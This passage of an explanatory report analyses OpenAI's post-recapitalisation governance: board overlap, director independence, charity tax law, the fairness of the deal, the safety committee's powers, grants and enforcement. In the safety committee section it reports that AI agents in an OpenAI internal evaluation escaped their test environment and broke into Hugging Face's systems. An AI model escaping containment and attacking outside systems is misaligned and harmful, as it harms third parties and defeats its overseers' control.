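| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

Two of the eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. The other nine serve on both boards: Bret Taylor (the chair), Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Vélez and Vince. The OpenAI Report Card still reported eleven directors in October 2026, two of them serving only the nonprofit.

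Christiano joined the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. The Report Card, which is hostile to OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. One could argue from the wording that it did not meet the requirement, because the MOU refers to a "current" director and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the charity. This suggests that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board, and nobody did. However, Christiano was a current director of the Foundation when the deadline arrived, so OpenAI's reading is at least as natural. A newcomer who had never voted on the company's plans may also be more independent than a colleague who had just left its board.

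### Counting the independent directors

Whether OpenAI Group has an independent majority depends on which ties disqualify a director. If only employment does, eight of the company's nine directors are independent. In the membership list it published before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent.

Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Four of them, Altman, Taylor, Vélez and Vince, have interests that also raise the conflict questions discussed earlier. The other two are D'Angelo, who runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, and Ogunlesi, who founded an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. If all these ties were disqualifying, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, and the company would breach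 paragraph 15.

That count is probably too strict, because Vélez and Vince have only modest customer ties. If both men count as independent but the other four do not, the company has five independent directors out of nine, a majority of one. That majority would depend on two chief executives whose companies are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its reasons. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed the standard its board uses, confirmed that the three committees exist, or named their members. A listed company normally has to tell shareholders which directors it considers independent. But stock exchanges do not require an independent majority if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's board, so OpenAI Group could probably use this exemption after listing. The MOU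 would then be the main rule requiring an independent majority, and its definition of independence is the loosest of those in the comparison.

### Whether the overlap defeats oversight

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, argued that the overlap undermines the Foundation's most obvious power over the company. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but nearly all of them also sit on its own board. The newsletter Obsolete, which reported Hedley's view in October 2025, also quoted a less pessimistic former employee, Todor Markov, who pointed out that Foundation directors owe a legal duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can still act if they neglect it.

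The arithmetic supports Hedley. If all eleven Foundation directors vote, a majority is six. To remove a company director, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the other nine, all of whom sit on the company's board and would be judging decisions they had helped to make. Markov's point is that an outside official can challenge a failure of oversight afterwards, but this does not make the charity's board more willing to exercise oversight in the first place.

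OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep its mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned. The Foundation and the company have the same mission under the MOU, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the charity and the business as two ways of pursuing it. Two boards that disagreed could delay urgent decisions or give managers conflicting instructions. Shared directors also hear about the company's plans directly, whereas a separate charity board might know only what managers chose to report.

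The Foundation needs information about the company, but it can get it without having so many of its directors vote on the company's board. Kolter can attend every meeting of that board and its committees as an observer, and the MOU entitles him to the information the company's directors regularly receive. Christiano is also an observer. If observers can learn enough to oversee safety, other Foundation directors could follow the company's finances as observers.

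Unity is a stronger argument for sharing directors when the charity and the company have the same interests. Parent companies often share directors with subsidiaries they own outright, and this does little harm because nobody else owns the subsidiary. OpenAI's case is different because other investors hold about three-quarters of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, so the duties of a director who sits on both boards should coincide. On most other matters, the company's directors may also weigh shareholders' interests, and those of the other shareholders may conflict with the charity's.

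Not For Private Gain describes a proposal that shows how this could happen. OpenAI reportedly suggested that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but did not make clear whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. If the company issued new shares, all its owners would share the cost in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation's share of the cost would be about $9.5 billion, assuming it then held 22.3% of the company. The coalition bases that percentage on the assumption that the whole March funding round consisted of new shares. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would lose the full $42.6 billion and the other investors would lose nothing.

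The charity's directors should clearly prefer new shares, but nine of them also owe duties to the company, whose other investors would prefer the opposite. Training on both sets of duties would help these directors recognise the conflict, but they would still have to vote. The MOU assigns this training to the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, which is slightly awkward because the training is partly meant to remind directors that the charity may need protecting from the company.

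The Foundation could refer such a decision to a committee of directors who serve only the charity, and give that committee its own lawyers and financial advisers. At present the committee would consist of Kolter and Christiano, both technical experts on AI. Their appointments strengthen oversight of safety, where the mission already comes first by law. The charity has no comparable pair of directors to defend its financial interests, and the two boards' duties are more likely to diverge on financial matters. The Foundation could fix this by appointing at least two more directors, with financial and legal experience, who serve only on its board.

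### Unpaid trustees in England

English charity law has a stronger presumption against financial ties. Because a charity normally cannot pay its trustees without specific authority, its chief executive usually attends board meetings without being a trustee. The trustees who supervise management are therefore mostly volunteers rather than employees. Altman's seat on the Foundation's board would be unusual in an English charity.

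One exception to the rule, in the Charities Act 2011, allows a charity to pay a trustee for services under a written agreement if the amount is reasonable, paid trustees remain a minority and other conditions are met. The minority limit has a similar effect to California's cap. The Charity Commission also advises a charity with a trading subsidiary to have at least one trustee who is not a director of the subsidiary, and at least one director of the subsidiary who is not a trustee. At OpenAI, two of the nonprofit's directors are not on the for-profit company's board, but everyone on the company's board is apparently also a director of the nonprofit.

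An unpaid trustee can still lack independence, for example by running a customer of the charity, working for its main donor or owning shares in a supplier. Volunteers may also have less time to question full-time managers, and a charity that offers no pay may struggle to recruit people who understand advanced AI but do not already earn their living from it. The English default deals well with dependence on management and leaves the other ties to the rules on conflicts of interest.

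### Whether good governance prevents losses

In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), Erica Harris, Christine Petrovits and Michelle Yetman studied whether better-governed charities are less likely to lose money to theft and other misuse. They used charities' answers to a Form 990 question about whether the charity learned during the year of a significant diversion of its assets, meaning an unauthorised use such as embezzlement. A diversion is significant if it exceeds the smallest of $250,000, 5% of the charity's receipts and 5% of its assets. For a testing charity with receipts of $5 million and assets of $2 million, a diversion of just over $100,000 would count.

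In a sample of 1,528 American charities between 2008 and 2012, those with stronger governance were less likely to report a diversion of assets. The safeguards associated with a lower risk included audits, monitoring by lenders and government funders, and keeping management in-house. None of these measures how many directors are independent, so the study is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for any particular definition of independence.

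It also cannot show that the safeguards caused the difference. Lenders and government agencies tend to choose charities that are already well run, and careful managers may both welcome audits and prevent theft in other ways. A badly run charity may also never notice that money is missing, or may notice but report no theft, which would make weak governance look safer than it is. Audits can uncover thefts that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so their true benefit could be larger than the figures suggest.

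The study is least informative about a charity like the OpenAI Foundation, because a deal the board has approved does not normally count as a diversion, even if its terms favour a director's company or the subsidiary's investors. A charity could give away billions of dollars through such deals and have no diversion to report.

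## Charities that control AI companies: the OpenAI Foundation

In the recapitalisation, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up much of its control over the company and its claim to the largest profits in exchange for about a quarter of the shares. Tax law on charities that own businesses partly determines whether it could do this, and on what terms.

### When a charity may own a business

American tax law treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, so a subsidiary's business does not normally count as the activity of the charity that owns it. Suppose the imaginary testing charity moves its confidential tests for developers into a subsidiary corporation. If the subsidiary makes a $1 million profit, it pays 21% in federal tax and can pass the remaining $790,000 to the charity as a dividend, on which the charity usually owes no tax. The confidential tests no longer endanger the charity's tax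 exemption, even if they bring in more money than its donors do.

To count as separate from the charity, the subsidiary needs a genuine business purpose, its own accounts and managers who run it day to day, and the charity has to deal with it on fair terms. If the subsidiary is only a shell, the IRS can treat its business as the charity's. Sharing directors is not usually enough by itself for the IRS to do this.

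The charity also has to do enough charitable work of its own. In Revenue Ruling 64-182 (1964), the IRS accepted a charity that got most of its income from renting out an office building, because its grants were "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. The IRS has never set a percentage for this test. English charities also use trading subsidiaries, which commonly donate their profits to the parent charity and so pay little corporation tax.

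Partnerships are riskier for a charity because tax law treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own. A charity that puts its main work into a partnership with a company can keep its tax exemption only if the partnership serves the charitable purpose. The IRS explained how it judges this in Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), which describes two nonprofits that each put a hospital into a jointly owned company taxed as a partnership.

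The charity that keeps its exemption appoints three of the company's five directors, the governing documents put the community's health ahead of the owners' profits, and an unrelated firm manages the hospital. The charity that loses its exemption appoints only half the board, the company has no obligation to put charity first, and a subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital under a contract that the subsidiary can renew at its discretion.

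In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), the Tax Court applied similar reasoning to a nonprofit whose only activity was its share in a surgery centre. The nonprofit and its for-profit partner had equal votes, and the partner's affiliate ran the centre under a long contract. The court concluded that the nonprofit had given up effective control, and an appeals court agreed in 2001.

*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) was a closer case. A Texas charity had put its hospitals into a partnership with the hospital company HCA and kept a 45.9% stake. The charity chose half the board and had some power to dissolve the partnership if the hospitals strayed from their charitable purpose, but an HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals. The Fifth Circuit could not tell from the documents who really controlled the partnership and sent the case back for trial. A jury decided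 for the charity in 2004.

This test, which looks at real control, mattered to OpenAI because its 2019 company was a partnership. The company's formal structure resembled that of the hospital that kept its exemption, because the nonprofit controlled the partnership and the mission came before investors' returns. But in November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days, which casts doubt on how much control the board could exercise.

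The recapitalisation turned the business into a corporation, so the joint venture test no longer applies to it directly. Federal tax law therefore does not require the OpenAI Foundation to control OpenAI Group, though it forbids the Foundation from giving control away to benefit private investors. The duty to keep exercising that control comes mainly from state charity law and the MOU.

### What private foundation status would change

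The Foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its first tax filing since the recapitalisation. The New York Times reported the figure on 1 December 2026, in an article that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The Foundation now has more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. Unlike the Gates Foundation, it is not classified as a private foundation, and its whole structure depends on this.

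Congress imposed special rules on private foundations in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of companies while little money reached charity. The table shows how the three most important rules would apply to the OpenAI Foundation if it were a private foundation.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Bans most sales, loans and leases between the foundation and its insiders, even on fair terms | Could also cover some deals between insiders and the company it controls |
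| Payout | Spend about 5% of the value of investment assets each year on charitable work | About $8.4 billion a year on assets of $167 billion |
| Business holdings | The foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock | Would have to give up control of OpenAI Group |

The ban on self-dealing by private foundations would cover deals that California's self-dealing statute may not. A contract between an insider and a company the foundation controls can count as indirect self-dealing. The ban also extends to companies in which insiders together hold more than 35% of the votes. Altman owns about a third of Helion, so the ban might not cover a contract with Helion unless other insiders' shares brought the total above 35%.

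The present structure would violate the limit on business holdings. Voting stock is usually measured by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's board, so it would exceed the limit even if it sold all its ordinary shares. An exception that Congress added in 2018 lets a private foundation own a whole company if the company runs independently and gives all its profits to charity. OpenAI Group does not qualify because other investors own most of it. The same rules would prevent Ai2, which filed as a private foundation for 2024, from copying OpenAI's structure.

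The law exempts some holdings from both the payout rule and the limit on holdings if they are part of a charity's charitable work and not investments. OpenAI could argue that the Foundation's stake qualifies, but that would be hard to maintain because the Foundation expects the shares to pay for tens of billions of dollars in grants.

A charity can have a great deal of wealth from one company and still be "public". To qualify through donations, a charity normally needs to get at least a third of its support from the public, or a tenth if it has other signs of public character. Support includes dividends but not gains from selling shares. A charity with $20 million in small donations could therefore sell $2 billion of stock and pass easily. If it received the same $2 billion as dividends, public donations would be about 1% of its support and it would fail. If the Foundation relies on this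 test, it has a reason to prefer selling shares to collecting dividends.

Congress acted in 1969 out of worry that a charity's managers may care more about the business than the charity. That worry applies to OpenAI at least as much as to a family foundation. But a 20% limit would remove the charity's control over safety, which is the main public benefit of the arrangement. The payout and self-dealing rules would not interfere with that control, and the Foundation could adopt both voluntarily.

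### From capped profits to the recapitalisation

OpenAI created its partnership in 2019 to raise money from investors while limiting their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

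Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation would have run and controlled the business, while the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

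OpenAI reversed that part of the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office said the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, in an announcement reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. OpenAI kept its plan to abolish the profit caps, and did so when it completed the recapitalisation in October.

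The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the board and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security only |
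| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion, according to press reports | 26% of the equity, plus a right to more shares |
| Role in governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond its control over safety and appointments |

Much of the disagreement about the outcome comes from the choice of comparison. The nonprofit did far better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, and the attorneys general deserve much of the credit. But it has much less control than it had in 2019. Because the nonprofit could have refused to give up that control, the 2019 structure is the fairer starting point for judging whether it got enough in return.

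### What the Foundation owns

The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. At the end of the year, it held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion.

These values are estimates, not a market capitalisation (Claims Journal, 2026). If the Foundation still owned 26% at the end of 2025, the value of its equity implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the diluted stake of 22.3% that Not For Private Gain assumes would be worth about $190 billion. A 10% fall in the company's value at the end of 2025 would have cost the Foundation $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times what it gave away that year.

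The share rights, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes as warrants, are harder to assess. They entitle the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, an average of 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls this "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed the number of shares.

### Whether the charity got a fair price

The nonprofit was entitled to a small share of ordinary profits and all extraordinary profits. It exchanged this for a share of both that was larger than its previous share of ordinary profits. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how likely extraordinary profits were.

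A simplified example shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose that under the old arrangement the nonprofit owned 2% of the first $1 trillion of the company's value and all of the value above that. The $1 trillion figure is invented because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps.

| Eventual value of the company | Old claim | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
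| $1.32 trillion | About $344 billion | About $344 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the company will be worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, the old claim is worth more on average than the 26% stake when the probability of the higher value is above about 4%. The warrant would close the gap at $5 trillion only if it gave the Foundation more than half the company. The size of the caps is the most important missing number in the dispute, because if they allowed investors the first $4 trillion instead of the first $1 trillion, the 26% stake would be worth more in either case.

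OpenAI's best argument is that the old claim was less valuable than it looks in such a table. Building frontier models takes enormous capital, and investors may refuse to provide it if somebody else keeps the largest gains. A claim on everything above $1 trillion is worthless if the caps prevent the company from ever reaching that threshold. The new terms also give the Foundation valuable shares that it can use for grants much sooner. OpenAI says the Foundation is positioned to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

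The attorneys general reviewed the deal themselves instead of relying solely on OpenAI's valuation. Jennings's review aimed to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly, protect the safety mission and keep the nonprofit in control. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and Bonta said that the concessions it obtained would ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose".

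However, neither Jennings's announcement nor the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) puts a value on what the nonprofit gave up. The memorandum makes California's non-objection conditional on the recapitalisation being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but relies on information and representations from OpenAI for that judgement. California also reserved its rights in case the information turned out to be wrong.

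Not For Private Gain says it would welcome the outcome if the shares and the warrant matched the expected value of the old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI has shown investors. It thinks a match is unlikely and, without one, regards the deal as a loss for the public. It also objects that the nonprofit lost the right to decide what happens to AGI, which money cannot easily replace.

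The negotiations clearly got the nonprofit a better price. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that share would have been worth $44 billion to $96 billion. The remaining $34 billion to $86 billion of the Foundation's $130 billion stake came from getting a larger share, not from the company's growth.

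That still does not show that $130 billion was enough. The attorneys general had better information than the public, so their decision not to object is real evidence that the terms were defensible. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by publishing the old caps and the terms of the warrant. This seems unlikely to cause commercial harm now that the caps no longer exist.

### The control terms

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create other stock that can vote for directors (with an exception for some acquisitions). It needs the same approval for changes to its charter or bylaws that would particularly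 harm the Class N holder. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

These rights do not depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns. However, according to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, that is at most three directors.

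When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation's 26% stake made such a vote difficult to win against its wishes. Holders of about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have had to agree, including Microsoft, which held 27% of all shares. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Even so, a director who repeatedly put the mission ahead of returns would know that investors had some means of retaliating.

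#### The mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission first and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which lets the board decide how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains.

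If a model could help criminals break into hospitals' computers, the directors must not treat a competitor's imminent launch of something similar as a reason to release it. When setting a subscription price, they may weigh investors' returns in the normal way. Many decisions are less clear-cut. A campaign against a safety law could affect the public more than any one model, but Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of "safety and security".

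A rule that puts the mission first also depends on the mission's wording. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its statement when it restructured. The practical effect is probably small, because the MOU binds both organisations to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and requires OpenAI Group to publish and use the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

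#### The committee's approval right

The Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety and security of model development and release throughout OpenAI. It can require safety measures or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general, but has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

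The secrecy matters because the general wording leaves unclear when the company must seek the committee's approval. A committee that approves only finished products has much less influence than one that approves the training of a dangerous model or the conditions under which staff test it.

#### Free services and notice to the state

The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology, research access and operational support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company therefore subsidises the charity, which is the reverse of the usual concern about private benefit. Neither side can use the arrangement to destroy the value of the other's intellectual property, and the company cannot end it without the Foundation's written consent.

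The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. An incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period.

The notice gives the attorney general time to object but is not a veto. The notice requirement also does not cover a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares or an issue of new shares to investors, either of which could greatly reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company without affecting its formal control.

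### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence comes from the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, the committee caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

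This shows that the committee has some power in practice, but the public cannot judge how much without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why. Two postponements of a few days to finish a test would show much less power than keeping a finished product off the market for three months while a rival gained customers. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

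A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the models had not been released. The committee's authority also covers development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing the investigation. According to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*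 names both the Foundation and the company as defendants over the attack.

No board committee can supervise every experiment, and directors elsewhere rely on managers for the same reason. This committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. These limits make it more important for the committee to have its own staff, who could learn about problems before managers decided to report them. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to help oversee the company.

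Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests that OpenAI's leaders may not see this as a gap. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, Taylor said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable description of where the research happens, but it omits the nonprofit's responsibility for safety. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit so that the company does not make the final decisions about safety.

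The Foundation cannot use a lack of resources as an excuse. It can require the company to lend it employees, and the Foundation's own board settles any dispute about how many it needs. But borrowed employees might hesitate to criticise managers they will later return to, so the Foundation would do better to hire its own. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.006% of its assets.

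Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the committee more expertise but no more staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these figures are subjective. Christiano also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. A committee member who says this in public is unlikely to approve a release merely to avoid an argument, but to meet Christiano's standard OpenAI must also disclose more about the committee's work.

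The company's annual report would be an obvious place to do so. The MOU requires the company to publish at least one a year on its progress towards the mission, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not published one by September, when Not For Private Gain listed what the report should contain. The most useful items would be OpenAI's definition of "safety and security", the dates of and reasons for the committee's interventions, and the number of staff who support the committee. OpenAI would have to withhold some details of dangerous capabilities, but it could report all three items without them.

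### The grants

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, about 0.02% of its year-end assets. Measuring its giving against those assets is slightly unfair because it received its shares only in late October. A private foundation would have owed a 5% payout for only about two months of 2025 and had until the end of 2026 to make it.

The figures for 2026 are a better guide. In March the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, according to OpenAI. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. Even the full $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025, and at $1 billion a year the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years.

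The Foundation's slow start may be reasonable. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Its early hires include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, for AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science grantmaker, for disease research. A new organisation that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it, and the Foundation's shares in OpenAI are difficult to sell while the company remains private. But if the Foundation's leaders believe, as Altman does, that AGI may arrive within a few years, they have an unusually strong reason to hurry.

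Critics also worry about who benefits from the grants. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money to the same project. If the Foundation spends $100 million on something that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid for, the other shareholders, who own about 74% of the company, save about $74 million.

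That would be a private benefit, and it would be hard to call it incidental, because the Foundation could have helped the same workers by letting the company pay. The case is much weaker if the company would not have contributed, or if the Foundation's money expanded the project. The Foundation can avoid the problem by recording why it should fund a project instead of the company. The same question will arise if it funds courses that teach people to use ChatGPT, or declines to fund safety research that might expose faults in OpenAI's models.

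### What a safety delay costs the charity

The Foundation's shares give it a financial reason to avoid the decisions it was given control to make. Suppose the SSC holds back a model for three months, and the delay reduces the company's value by $10 billion. The Foundation's 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion, about 63 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025, leaving its directors with less money for disease research.

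Suppose that releasing the model immediately would create a 1% chance of $2 trillion in harm to the public. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the shareholders' combined loss. A charity that exists to benefit humanity should order the delay. Investors might still prefer the release, because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

The mission-only rule is supposed to settle this case. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the natural reading is that directors must ignore its $2.6 billion loss along with other stockholders' losses. But a director could argue that the Foundation's grants also serve the mission, so losing the money to pay for them should count as harm to the mission rather than as a pecuniary interest. If directors accept that argument, almost any commercial advantage could count as a benefit to humanity. The SSC would do better to exclude the Foundation's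 wealth from safety decisions and say so in its written procedures.

The warrant makes the conflict somewhat worse. Not For Private Gain objects that a reward for growing tenfold within 15 years favours speed where caution might serve the public better. If the delay also cut the warrant's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose another $2.7 billion. The incentive would be strongest near the deadline, when a short delay could decide whether the Foundation received any additional shares.

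The old structure had this conflict too. In the example, the nonprofit's 2% stake would have limited its loss to $200 million if the company's value was below the caps, but above them it would have lost the whole $10 billion. The main advantage of the caps was that investors who had already reached their maximum return gained nothing more from a faster release.

Financial interests can also favour safety. A serious accident could cost the company more than a delay, through lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions, so a large long-term shareholder has a reason to avoid one. This incentive works best for accidents that the company would pay for, and badly for a catastrophe so large that no company could compensate the victims.

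Because the Class N rights are separate from the ordinary shares, the Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares without giving up control. If it cut its stake to 10%, the same delay would cost it $1 billion instead of $2.6 billion, and it would have cash for grants. But its directors on the company's board would be less protected, since the other shareholders could dismiss them with the votes of 74% of their shares instead of 90%. The Foundation would also miss gains on the shares it sold if the company's value kept rising. Even so, no ordinary charity would keep nearly all its wealth in one company, and this charity also has to regulate the company.

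A stock market listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its OpenAI shares gradually, and would replace estimates of its wealth with a market price. OpenAI's filing in June 2026 made it the third of the leading AI companies to move towards a listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

The same market price would show what each safety decision cost investors. If the SSC delayed a model and the shares fell by 2% that afternoon, everyone would see the loss but not the harm the delay had prevented. The MOU does not require the Foundation's approval for a listing itself, although it might for some of the steps involved. The Foundation should therefore insist that the offering documents state plainly that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will continue, and that the committee may stop a release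 regardless of the effect on the share price.

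## Who can enforce the rules

American law rarely lets members of the public sue to enforce a charity's purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but if it agreed to a stock market listing that weakened its safety committee, almost none of the people it is meant to benefit could take it to court.

### Who may sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular case, and it usually belongs to the person who suffered the harm. A charity has no owners, so when its directors misuse its assets, the loss falls on the public in general. Courts therefore leave enforcement mainly to the state attorney general, who represents the public. This also saves charities from spending donations to defend against lawsuits by people who merely disagree with them. AI charities would otherwise attract many such lawsuits, because some people think nobody should build advanced AI and others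 think safety groups are holding it back.

If the directors of the imaginary testing charity sold its software to their own company for one dollar, a hospital that relied on the charity's free tests would suffer a real loss. But so would every other user, and the hospital could only complain to the attorney general, who is free to ignore such complaints. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), submitted in April 2025 by a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, accused OpenAI's nonprofit of letting private interests profit from its charitable assets.

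Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, others who may sue over a breach of charitable trust include the charity itself, its directors and officers, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. The attorney general can also give a private person, known as a relator, permission to sue.

Directors are the best placed of those who can enforce the rules because they see the charity's decisions from the inside. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of trustees to sue the majority, partly because an attorney general may never hear of the wrongdoing. The same court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses their seat during the case can continue it, so a board cannot end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it.

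But a director has to sue before leaving the board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who helped to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, lost their seats within days, when Altman returned. OpenAI's nonprofit is also incorporated in Delaware, whose highest court refused in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf.

A donor who makes an unconditional gift traditionally has no more right to sue over its use than a stranger. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that a foundation could not sue a university it accused of misusing its scholarship money. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), however, the donor had given $1 million for a professorship under a written agreement with conditions, and a California appeal court treated the agreement as a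 contract that the donor could enforce. A funder that wants an AI evaluator never to take money from developers should therefore write this condition into the grant agreement.

Some courts also allow suits by a small, identifiable group with a special interest in a charity, such as residents of a charitable care home. Few AI charities have such beneficiaries. Researchers on a training programme that stopped paying their promised stipends might qualify, but users of a published benchmark almost certainly would not.

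Anyone can report a charity to the IRS, but nobody outside the agency can force it to act. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that parents of Black schoolchildren had no standing to challenge the IRS's failure to deny tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools. Tax confidentiality rules also prevent the IRS from telling a complainant most of what it did about the complaint.

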